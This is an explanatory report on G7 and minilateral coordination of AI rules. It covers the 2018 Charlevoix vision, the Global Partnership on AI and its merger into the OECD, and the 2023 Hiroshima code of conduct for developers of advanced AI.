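# How the G7 and other small groups of states coordinate rules on advanced AI

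## How the G7 and other small groups of states make rules

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The leaders meet once a year, and their ministers and officials meet throughout the year. Six of the members first met in 1975 to discuss inflation and recession after the oil shock. The digital ministers put artificial intelligence (AI) on their agenda in 2016, and the leaders did so in 2018. Since then, the G7 and a few other small groups have tried to agree on how companies should develop, test and release the most capable AI systems. None of these groups can pass laws, so the value of the texts they produce depends on who agreed to them and what governments and companies do with them afterwards.

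The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a chemistry experiment. The G7 texts of 2023 use "advanced AI systems" to mean much the same thing.

Governments have a reason to coordinate on advanced AI models because someone in one country can use a model run by a company in a second country to attack a hospital's computers in a third. At an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October 2026, the French chair described two kinds of risk, according to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Some risks come from the model itself (security problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a system). Others come from people who misuse it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical,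 biological or radiological capabilities. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution analysis, adds the concern that where national rules diverge, companies can play one country's rules off against another's, and governments may end up competing to be the most lenient.

### What a minilateral forum is

A minilateral forum, or club, is a small, invitation-only group of states that coordinates outside the bodies open to all states. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the term "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), an essay on the spread of informal groups, and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. In *Minilateralism*, which *Foreign Policy* published in 2009, Naím pointed to trade talks that had stalled since 1994 and to the many countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse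 gases but missed their targets. He proposed bringing together "the smallest possible number of countries" that could have the largest possible effect on a given problem, instead of trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree.

Naím called this the magic number and worked it out for each problem. For climate it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. For trade it was also about 20, because the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, India and Brazil, accounted for 85 percent of the world economy. Tackling nuclear proliferation required 21 countries, and tackling African poverty required about a dozen, including the countries most in need. Under his proposal, any other country willing to follow the rules could join the resulting deals.

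Under the formula, states start with a problem and choose members to suit it. The G7 instead has a fixed membership, which dates from the economic worries of the 1970s, and takes up one problem after another. So a general argument for small groups does not by itself show that the G7 has the right members for AI.

Naím expected excluded countries to call the method undemocratic, and critics have complained ever since that small groups lack legitimacy. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also objected that Naím and the first commentators had nearly ignored questions of legality and norms. Those questions matter for AI because almost everything the G7 has agreed lacks legal force.

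Small groups such as the G7 differ from multilateral bodies such as the United Nations, which has 193 members, because multilateral bodies are open to all or nearly all states. Scholars sometimes use "multilateral" more loosely. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) uses John Ruggie's 1992 definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. The G7 can meet that definition, but it doesn't meet the narrower one Natorski takes from Vincent Pouliot, which also requires multilateral practice to be inclusive and institutionalised.

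A treaty alliance such as NATO also has a limited membership, but its members have signed a charter with legal obligations and maintain a permanent staff. A bilateral deal has only two parties, as in the AI security partnership that Canada and the United Kingdom renewed on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Both countries also belong to the G7, and a government can pursue the same aim in several formats at once.

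### How the G7 works

The six founders met at Rambouillet in France in 1975, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over the annexation of Crimea. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission both attend, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* describes the EU as a "nonenumerated" member, one that takes part fully but isn't counted among the seven. The EU does not hold the rotating presidency. It hosted the June 2014 summit in Brussels, as the G7 Research Group's *Background Note and Facts about the EU's Role and Action* (2014) records, but only because the leaders had refused to go to Sochi for the meeting that Russia had planned. Eight parties therefore take part in practice, and France, Germany and Italy are represented both individually and through the EU.

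The G7 presidency is a one-year chairmanship that changes hands every 1 January. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* lists the order as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country sets the year's priorities, hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. It also supplies the resources, since the group has none of its own, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). This gives the presiding country considerable power for a year, but any longer project depends on whether the next host is interested.

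Leaders do not usually write the texts they adopt. Each has a personal representative called a sherpa, after the Himalayan mountain guides. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* explains that sherpas carry out most of the negotiations for the summit, with help from deputies (sous-sherpas) in the foreign and finance ministries and from senior diplomats called political directors. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally serves as sherpa for both the G7 and the G20.

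The 2026 meetings followed the usual sequence. The sherpas first met at Versailles from 20 to 23 January, according to the calendar in *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026), by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Ministers met through the spring, including the digital ministers in Paris on 29 May. The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, and the digital ministers met again online on 20 October to follow up.

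Most of this work happens in ministerial tracks. Each track is a yearly series of meetings for one kind of minister, supported by working groups of officials. France set up seven for 2026: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. The French Foreign Ministry expected almost 60 working groups to meet within or across these tracks. Thirteen engagement groups, which represent business, trade unions, scientists and others outside government, could make recommendations but had no vote.

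AI falls under more than one G7 track. 春夏冬 lists four existing G7 channels that dealt with some part of frontier model security by October 2026. The digital ministers had one working group and national cybersecurity agencies had another. Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors met in the finance track, and a fourth group of officials dealt with cyber questions in the foreign affairs track. A digital minister can therefore agree to something that the finance track has never discussed, and if the sherpas don't notice, probably nobody will.

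The G7 also invites other countries to its summits, but these guests do not join every discussion. Canada invited nine countries in 2025, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in 2026. At the October meeting, France's five guests joined the item on protecting young people online. Only the G7 members and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took part in the item on AI security. The OECD is a body of mostly rich countries, and its staff support the G7's AI work.

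The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or legal existence. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text, and it has no penalty for a member that breaks a promise. The "G7 sanctions" on Russia are measures that the members coordinated but each imposed under its own laws. Filer, in *The Era of Tech Minilaterals is Here. Will they prove effective?*, attributes both the speed and the main weakness of such groups to their informality. Because they have no staff or budget, nobody has the job of remembering what worked. A former official of one such group told Filer that "without institutionalisation, when leaders change we could just disappear." The scholars Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry have proposed a permanent secretariat for the G7 and a troika, in which several presidencies would share the work (cited in Kirton 2026).

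### Declarations and chair's statements

A G7 meeting can end with a text that the members agree on or one that the chair issues, and what the members have promised depends heavily on which it is.

Declarations, communiqués and joint statements are texts that all members have agreed on. Officials negotiate the wording, often late into the night, and ministers or leaders then approve it. Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve* describes Ukraine and the Middle East as the hard parts of the negotiations before a foreign ministers' meeting in Quebec in March 2025. Leaders rarely depart from this routine, but at Biarritz in 2019 they wrote a one-page declaration themselves. Agence Europe explains that President Macron wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year's summit at Charlevoix, where President Trump left and then withdrew American support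 for the communiqué less than a day after it was agreed.

A chair's statement is a text that the presidency issues on its own responsibility, and other members need not have agreed to it line by line. Readers can usually recognise one by its grammar. The declaration that the G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) adopted in Paris in May opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". By contrast, Tajani (2024), in *Statement by Antonio Tajani*, wrote as Italy's foreign minister "in his capacity as Chair" and reported in the third person what the ministers had "reiterated". The French text of October 2026 is also a chair's statement. The French presidency "recognised" that frontier models cross borders, and members "were able to consider" several ways to coordinate better, which does not commit them to any of these.

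The label on a G7 text does not show how much the members agreed. The G7 Research Group, for example, calls the Chair's Summary of the 2025 summit "agreed" and counts commitments in it. The leaders produced no joint final communiqué in 2025 or 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations reads as a sign of deepening divisions. But the Evian summit still ended with nine consensus documents, according to *The G7 delivered, and displayed its limitations* (2026), from the French policy institute IDDRI. The leaders now seem to use separate statements instead, which let them agree where they can and leave out subjects on which they would have quarrelled. This has worked fairly well for AI, because it can have its own statement.

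### How a text without legal force can matter

Both kinds of text are soft law, meaning written commitments that create no legal obligation. Governments choose this form partly for speed. A treaty needs national ratification, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the technology may have changed by then. A leaders' statement takes effect on the day of the summit, but the next government can drop it just as quickly.

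Soft law gains influence when someone with real power adopts it, most clearly through legislation. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7 digital ministers in 2016, and the work passed to the OECD, which adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Kerry and colleagues trace how those principles then spread to 44 countries and into a G20 declaration. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, defines an AI system in words very close to the OECD's. Technical standards are another route. The AI Act lets companies show compliance by following standards, with a preference for international ones, so a non-binding principle can acquire legal weight when standards bodies turn it into a testing procedure.

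When a ministry procures AI services, it can require bidders to follow a voluntary code, which makes the code mandatory for any company that wants the contract. Public promises can also change company practice, even when no buyer demands it. If a firm promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities, journalists, customers and investors have a commitment to check it against, and in some countries a false promise can break consumer protection law. By October 2026, 31 organisations had reported publicly on how they apply the G7's code for AI developers, according to 春夏冬, although the G7 did not require them to.

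Before it worked on AI, the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which writes recommendations against money laundering. Countries across the world have put these recommendations into national law, even though they are not a treaty. A major reason is that the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. There is no comparable list for the G7's AI texts.

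It is also hard to tell what effect a soft-law text has had. Kerry and colleagues note that the G7 based its 2023 code on promises the White House had already obtained from leading developers. If a company keeps a promise it made before the code existed, its behaviour is weak evidence that the code works.

### The argument for small groups

Kerry and colleagues think a network of overlapping groups suits AI better than one central authority, and they treat the G7 as a natural place for initiatives to start. Their argument, like most defenses of small groups, holds only if fewer parties can agree more easily, the parties want similar things, and the group contains most of the capacity that matters.

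A group of *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral relations, because each party has a relation with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. The eight parties at the G7 table (seven states and the EU) have 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 relations, and the 193 members of the UN have 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528. The UN therefore has about 24 times as many parties as the G7 but about 660 times as many relations among them.

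That comparison exaggerates the difference in practice. States at the UN negotiate in blocs, and the General Assembly can decide by vote, so nobody has to settle 18,528 disputes. The need for consensus is probably a better argument for small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each party independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a given text. The chance that eight parties all accept it is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. For 193 parties it is 0.95¹⁹³, or about one in 20,000. Real governments watch one another and trade favours, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why large bodies that insist on consensus tend to end up with vague wording.

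Similar interests are harder to measure. The French Foreign Ministry credits the frankness of G7 talks to the shared values of democracy, human rights and free markets. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI to come from like-minded economic and security alliances, because AI has become part of the rivalry between China and the G7 countries. Shared values do seem to help, but they do not guarantee a shared policy. G7 members have fought over trade and climate for years. On AI, a liberal democracy whose companies sell frontier models can still disagree with one that buys them about how strict the rules should be.

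The case for the G7 depends most on the claim about capacity, since a small and friendly group with no influence over AI developers would be of little use. The evidence for this claim is good but uneven. The G7 countries produced about 45 percent of world output in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, well below the G20's 85 percent. Their share in AI is much larger. Kerry and colleagues, writing in February 2025, cite an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany together. They add that G7 governments have clear jurisdiction over many of the companies that build advanced AI models.

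Counting pairs treats every relation as equal, but the same figures show that American investment was more than 16 times that of France and Germany combined. Seven of the 28 relations at the G7 table involve the United States, and for rules on frontier models those seven matter far more than the other 21. The group's small size does not help if the United States does not want a rule. The other members have some leverage, because American companies want to sell in their markets and the EU can regulate what they sell there, but they can do little about a model that a company develops and uses only in the United States.

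The count also leaves out countries outside the group, notably China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared competitive with leading American ones on some benchmarks, despite American controls on the export of advanced chips. Adding China to the G7 would raise the number of relations only from 28 to 36, but the new ones would include the hardest. Kerry and colleagues themselves conclude that no broader consensus on military uses of AI is possible without an agreement between the United States and China. Naím's formula, applied strictly to frontier models, might well give a magic number close to two, the United States and China, and only the United States is in the G7.

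### Club goods

A club good is a benefit that members of a group can share among themselves and withhold from outsiders. Economists call clean air a public good because nobody can keep it from their neighbours. Many of the benefits that AI rules are meant to produce are also public goods. If a developer stops its model from helping people make a pathogen, every country is safer, including those that did nothing to help. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Club goods give governments a reason to join a group and stay in it, because they lose the benefits if they leave.

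A small group of states could offer its members benefits related to frontier models, such as early warnings about incidents, results of safety tests, and access to the models themselves. At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Membership can also bring prestige. Filer found that middle-sized powers value the reputation they gain from associating with better-known members. Mayer and Afterman, in *Do more clubbing*, advise such countries to join many clubs at once so that neither the United States nor China can dictate their technology policy. They cite the Climate Club, which the G7 set up, as a model of coordination outside the larger bodies.

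The relationship between members depends largely on who controls what they share. Any member can contribute reports of security incidents, and all members gain as more reports are shared. But the American government and a few companies decide who gets access to American models, so the other members are closer to customers than to partners. Withholding information can also reduce safety. A warning about a flaw that criminals could exploit does the most good when everyone who runs the affected software receives it, and many of those people live outside the G7.

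## The first G7 initiative on AI: Charlevoix and the Global Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2024

The G7's digital ministers took up AI two years before the leaders did. At Takamatsu in April 2016, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for developing AI, including that people should be able to control AI networks. The Japan Times (2016) reported that her colleagues generally supported further discussion. *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation by an official of Japan's communications ministry (Tsuchiya, 2018), says the aim was a "non-regulatory and non-binding" international framework. At Turin in 2017, the ministers added the phrase "human-centric A.I.", which the leaders used a year later.

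Canada held the presidency in 2018 and put AI on the leaders' agenda. Innovation ministers met in Montréal in March and agreed on a statement about growth, trust and inclusion. The leaders adopted their own text at Charlevoix on 9 June. President Trump disowned the summit's main communiqué but was "fully on board" with the AI text, according to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025).

### The Charlevoix Common Vision

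The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains 12 numbered commitments. It covers the risks of AI as it stood in 2018, when a typical worry was a hiring program that rejected too many women. The leaders promised to safeguard privacy, invest in cybersecurity and encourage companies to deal with bias, liability and misuse. They also promised guidance on human intervention in decisions made with AI. They did not mention people losing control of an AI system or using one to develop weapons, the dangers that the digital ministers discussed in October 2026.

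The leaders backed retraining, apprenticeships and science education, and labour market policies for people at risk of being left out. Inclusion comes up in almost every part of the text. The leaders wanted women and marginalised people to take part in AI as "creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers", and hoped investment in AI would increase support for unpaid caregivers, most of whom are women.

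The last commitment, on trade, is in slight tension with the ones about risk. The leaders oppose discriminatory trade practices, including demands that companies disclose their source code. Opposing these demands protects a company from a foreign government that wants to copy its product, but a regulator may have good reasons to inspect the code. The innovation ministers' March statement, in the version annexed to the summit documents (G7, 2018), recognised that governments have a legitimate interest in checking whether software is secure, but the leaders left that qualification out.

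Ten of the 12 commitments are to promote, support or encourage something. None has a deadline or a budget, and a government could have kept most of them by carrying on with what it was already doing. Kirton counts 24 AI commitments at the summit and classes 21 as dealing with risks. That category must be very broad, since far more than three of the 24 concern skills, investment and business use of AI. One commitment, to encourage "voluntary codes of conduct" for improving digital security in AI, anticipated the much wider code that the G7 wrote five years later.

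### The plan for an expert panel

Two days before the leaders adopted the Common Vision, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group of government experts, joined by specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, supported by "a small permanent structure". Canada and France would set up a task force to report by the end of the year on how to create the group, and the results would go to the rest of the G7.

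In December 2018 the two governments named it the International Panel on AI and published a mandate. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*), whose scientists assess published research but do no experiments. Governments then approve a summary line by line, so that climate negotiators can argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. Under the mandate, the AI panel would likewise write reports and assessments at its members' request, "in order to guide AI policy development" (Government of Canada).

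Unlike the climate panel, which any UN member can join, the AI panel planned by Canada and France would start with a few invited countries. (The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.) Climate scientists publish most of what they know, but AI companies keep much of their research private, so an AI panel would need the companies' cooperation. The draft design of May 2019, in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave industry seats on the steering committee alongside states, scientists and civil society. It also provided for an independent secretariat, and participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

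Critics saw problems with both the group's independence and its membership. The *Nature* article *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) urged the founders to shield the group from undue influence. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, attended the invitation-only forum that France held in Paris in autumn 2019 to develop the idea. In *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, Geist (2019) called it a global forum "that excluded the globe". France presented its approach at the forum as a "third way", distinct from those of China and the United States.

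### Why the United States stayed out, and then joined

By May 2019 France was reporting interest from the EU, India, New Zealand and every G7 member except the United States. This somewhat overstated Japan's interest. In November Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, said that Japan had not yet joined the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment", according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019).

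American officials thought the panel would be unnecessary bureaucracy and slow AI down. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED (2020) that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also said it seemed likely to duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. The complaint about heavy-handedness reflected a preference for lighter regulation, and the panel would have had no legal power. The complaint about duplication was stronger, and GPAI's members made much the same point in 2024.

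Because the G7 decides by consensus, American opposition kept the panel from becoming a G7 project. At Biarritz in August 2019, the G7 leaders and those of four guest countries did no more than "acknowledge" it as "an initiative proposed by Canada and France" (*Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation*, 2019). Canada and France continued with the countries that were willing. By January 2020, all the G7 members except the United States were meeting every two weeks with several other countries to plan the launch.

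The United States then took over the G7 presidency and changed its position. On 28 May 2020, White House officials led an online meeting of G7 science and technology ministers, who agreed to launch the body, now called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave China as the main reason. He said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition at the UN, and democracies needed shared principles to counter them. He added that American negotiators had worked to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to the Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), which carried the Associated Press interview.

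GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a much smaller plan than the 2019 draft. Members no longer promised to consider and advance the experts' conclusions, and the OECD would host the secretariat, which the draft had made independent. The 2018 mandate had been to guide AI policy, but GPAI was now to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and practical projects. The founders also tied GPAI to the OECD's AI principles, as the United States had suggested.

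It is harder to say which of these changes won the Americans over. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a Brookings essay by Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of the OECD's science and technology department, attributes the new name to American membership, saying the Trump administration disliked any echo of the climate panel. But the Biarritz text used the new name nine months before the United States joined, and the OECD secretariat was part of the plan by November 2019. Canada and France may have made these changes hoping to win Washington over. The limit on policy-making is the only change with a direct American statement that it mattered.

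### How the Global Partnership worked

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the seven G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined after the first meeting of its council, and by 2024 it had 29 members.

A council of ministers set the direction, and a smaller steering committee oversaw the work between meetings. Experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments did the work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders also asked the experts to study how AI could help with COVID-19.

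Two centres supported the experts, one in Montréal and one in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The centres provided researchers and administrators for the projects and planned a yearly meeting of all the experts. Japan later added a third in Tokyo. The secretariat at the OECD served the governments, so ministers and experts worked with staff from different organisations in different places. Canada hosted the first summit online in December 2020.

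### Why its influence stayed small

Wyckoff calls the growth from 15 to 29 members GPAI's most demonstrable success, though GPAI was meant to do research. In the same essay, Wyckoff finds "a dearth of useful outputs" and attributes it mainly to confusion about the mission. Many experts had joined expecting to make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European governments insisted that policy was for governments to make and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Experts grew frustrated, and some preferred to work with the OECD, whose expert network helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents.

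Another problem was that Canada and France ran the centres and organised nearly all the substantive work, so other members had little sense that GPAI was theirs. Governments find it very difficult to fund another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had also suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the uncertain funding led to high staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Members' contributions to the GPAI secretariat were €54,000 each in 2024. Even if all 29 had paid, the total would have been less than €1.6 million, though Canada, France and Japan paid for their centres separately.

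Wyckoff is not neutral, since the OECD hosted GPAI, was its closest competitor, and gained from the merger that the essay defends. Still, the essay's account of GPAI's mission fits what Kratsios said in 2020. GPAI's largest member had joined on condition that it make no policy, so it was always likely to disappoint experts who wanted to influence policy.

The leaders' attention had meanwhile moved elsewhere. They made no commitment on AI in 2020 or 2022, and their only one in 2021 was to try to rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" to AI, with GPAI's next summit in view. GPAI's staff and host kept it going through several changes of presidency. When generative AI (systems that produce text and images) became urgent in 2023, the G7 therefore already had a partnership with experts, staff and three years of experience. But a new set of leaders chose to give the work on generative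 AI to a new G7 working group, which was to cooperate with the OECD and GPAI.

### Absorption into the OECD

The OECD hosted GPAI under an agreement with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023. Members tried and failed to negotiate a new one that year, according to the concept note on the merger that GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group of initially 18 members spent the spring considering what to do next. The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. The executive council chose the merger on 7 March.

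Ministers received the final text on 26 June and had until 28 June to respond, with silence counting as approval. They announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July. Macron and Trudeau had discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy a few weeks earlier, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). The article concluded that GPAI had become "just another programme at the OECD".

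The merged partnership had 44 member countries, the 38 in the OECD and six others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). All members have equal rights, and all must consent before a new member joins. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat. Countries that do not contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, so the six non-OECD members together pay about €120,000. The experts of both organisations formed one community. The three centres stayed on with national funding but no longer ran the main programme.

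GPAI gained a policy role that the United States had refused it in 2020. Its plenary, where officials from all members meet at least twice a year, can approve policy work such as guidance documents, and Wyckoff expects GPAI's findings to feed directly into OECD recommendations. In exchange, GPAI gave up the independence that Canada and France had wanted in 2018. This looks like a reasonable trade, since an independent GPAI had produced little and the OECD already had the money and staff.

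The merger has done less for inclusion so far. Ministers said in 2024 that they would seek new members mainly among low- and middle-income countries. By 2026 the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* listed 46 countries and the EU, and the two new members were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income. GPAI now has more than 500 experts. Its council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside a larger AI summit hosted by India.

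## The Hiroshima AI Process of 2023: writing a code of conduct for developers

When Japan took over the G7 presidency in 2023, it first tried to bring the members' approaches to AI regulation closer together. The EU was negotiating its binding AI Act, while the United States, Japan and others preferred non-binding guidance. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who led the G7's digital working group that year, told a UN internet forum in October that Japan began by urging the Europeans to accept the value of an open environment for innovation (transcript in Digital Watch, *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI*, 2023). But the Europeans were still arguing about their own law, he said, and it was hard to find a position that everyone could share.

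Japan then settled for a more modest goal, interoperability. Under interoperability, countries can keep different rules as long as companies can see how the rules fit together and predict what each country will require. The digital ministers agreed on this at their meeting on 29 and 30 April. Generative AI was spreading quickly by then, but Iida said it had come up "all of a sudden" in March or April, which left the ministers too little time to deal with it, so they decided to continue after the leaders' summit in Hiroshima.

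The leaders discussed AI on 19 May at a working lunch of about 80 minutes, which also covered the world economy and trade, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). In their communiqué of 20 May, they told ministers to establish the "Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group and to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. They did not ask for a code of conduct or mention weapons or cyberattacks.

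### From the mandate to an agreement

Iida chaired the working group, which met online dozens of times from June. Its members negotiated both the guiding principles and the code. The published texts name no individual drafters.

The OECD contributed mostly early in the process. Its staff sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI and, over July and August, turned the answers into a report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (OECD, 2023). According to later testimony by Canada's privacy commissioner, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the members ranked disinformation as the top risk, followed by copyright, privacy and bias. The report gave the negotiators a shared list of problems to start from, but it probably doesn't explain why the finished code puts weapons and cyberattacks first among its risks.

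The ministers met by video for one hour on 7 September, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023). In the statement they adopted, they listed ten possible principles and promised the leaders a code for developers (G7, 2023). The working group dealt with developers first because it thought the development stage was the most urgent. It left companies that deploy AI, and ordinary users, for later in the year.

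Outsiders joined the process late. Iida called the October forum session "one of the very first steps" in sharing the G7's ideas with others. The panel included representatives of Meta, Microsoft, the Japanese company Preferred Networks, and the World Bank, as well as officials from Brazil and Indonesia. The Brazilian diplomat Luciano Mazza de Andrade praised Japan's leadership but warned against fragmented initiatives and called for an inclusive dialogue at the UN.

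On 13 October the European Commission opened a week-long public survey on the draft principles, which by then numbered 11. The survey asked how important each principle was, what was missing and how to monitor compliance, according to Moody's *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023). The answers were to inform the EU's position in the talks, as EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* explains. The leaders announced the final texts ten days after the survey closed, which left little time to revise them.

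Some of the wording changed. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) told developers to use watermarking or similar techniques so that people could recognise AI-generated content. The final version adds "where technically feasible". The draft also called for "data input controls and audits", but the final version dropped the audits. On copyright and personal data, the draft said that developers "should commit" to safeguards, whereas the code says they "are encouraged" to have them. These edits made the text easier for developers to accept and may reflect their comments, but a government that wanted a less demanding text could have asked for the same changes.

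The negotiators reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). The G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code in a statement on 30 October (G7, 2023). The digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December.

The leaders agreed on the code 163 days after giving their mandate, while the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to publication. A voluntary code is quicker mainly because no parliament has to pass it, but the drafters could also build on the commitments that American companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The developer Inflection AI's endorsement, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, presents the code as a way to extend those commitments beyond the United States. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta told the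 October forum that one of the July commitments was to invest in research on solutions to societal challenges, which is much the same as the code's ninth action.

The drafters also saved time by postponing the question of monitoring. They faced competition from other efforts to govern AI. According to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*, President Biden issued an executive order on AI the day the code came out, the EU was finalising its act, and the UN had just set up an advisory board. The United Kingdom was about to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A G7 text published the following spring would probably have had much less influence.

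### The four parts of the framework

The package that the G7 (2023) ministers endorsed in December is called the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It consists of:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
- the guiding principles, with one set for developers of advanced AI systems and another for all "AI actors"
- the Code of Conduct for developers
- cooperation on projects, including a "Global Challenge" with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO (the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation) to test ideas for countering disinformation.

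The projects and the principles for all AI actors were new in December. The ministers also adopted a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They planned to seek support from other governments, press more companies to commit to the code, develop proposals for monitoring, and put up a website listing the companies that had committed.

The G7 calls the code a "living document" and has promised to review and update it as necessary. The text has not changed since 2023, although the technology has changed a great deal. *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a detailed timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, still lists the 2023 version as the core document and records no revision.

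### What the 11 actions ask of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for companies, universities and public bodies that build the most advanced systems. The closest it comes to a prohibition is a statement in its introduction that organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems in ways that, among other things, "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not define "substantial". The code has the same 11 headings as the developers' principles and adds between a few lines and a full page under each on what to do.

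**Testing before and after release (actions 1 and 2).** Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should combine their own tests with "independent external testing" and use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. They should test in secure environments and at "several checkpoints", particularly before release. Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. Developers "commit to devote attention" to these "as appropriate". After release, they should watch for flaws, incidents and misuse, and "are encouraged to consider" paying outsiders who report problems.

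**Public reporting (action 3).** This is one of the code's more concrete requests. Developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases", with details of safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and red-teaming results. Readers can check whether a report exists, but the developer decides which releases are significant.

Under action 4, on incident reporting and information sharing, developers should "work towards" sharing information with one another, governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name an authority to receive the report. It also says that reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies a justification for withholding information.

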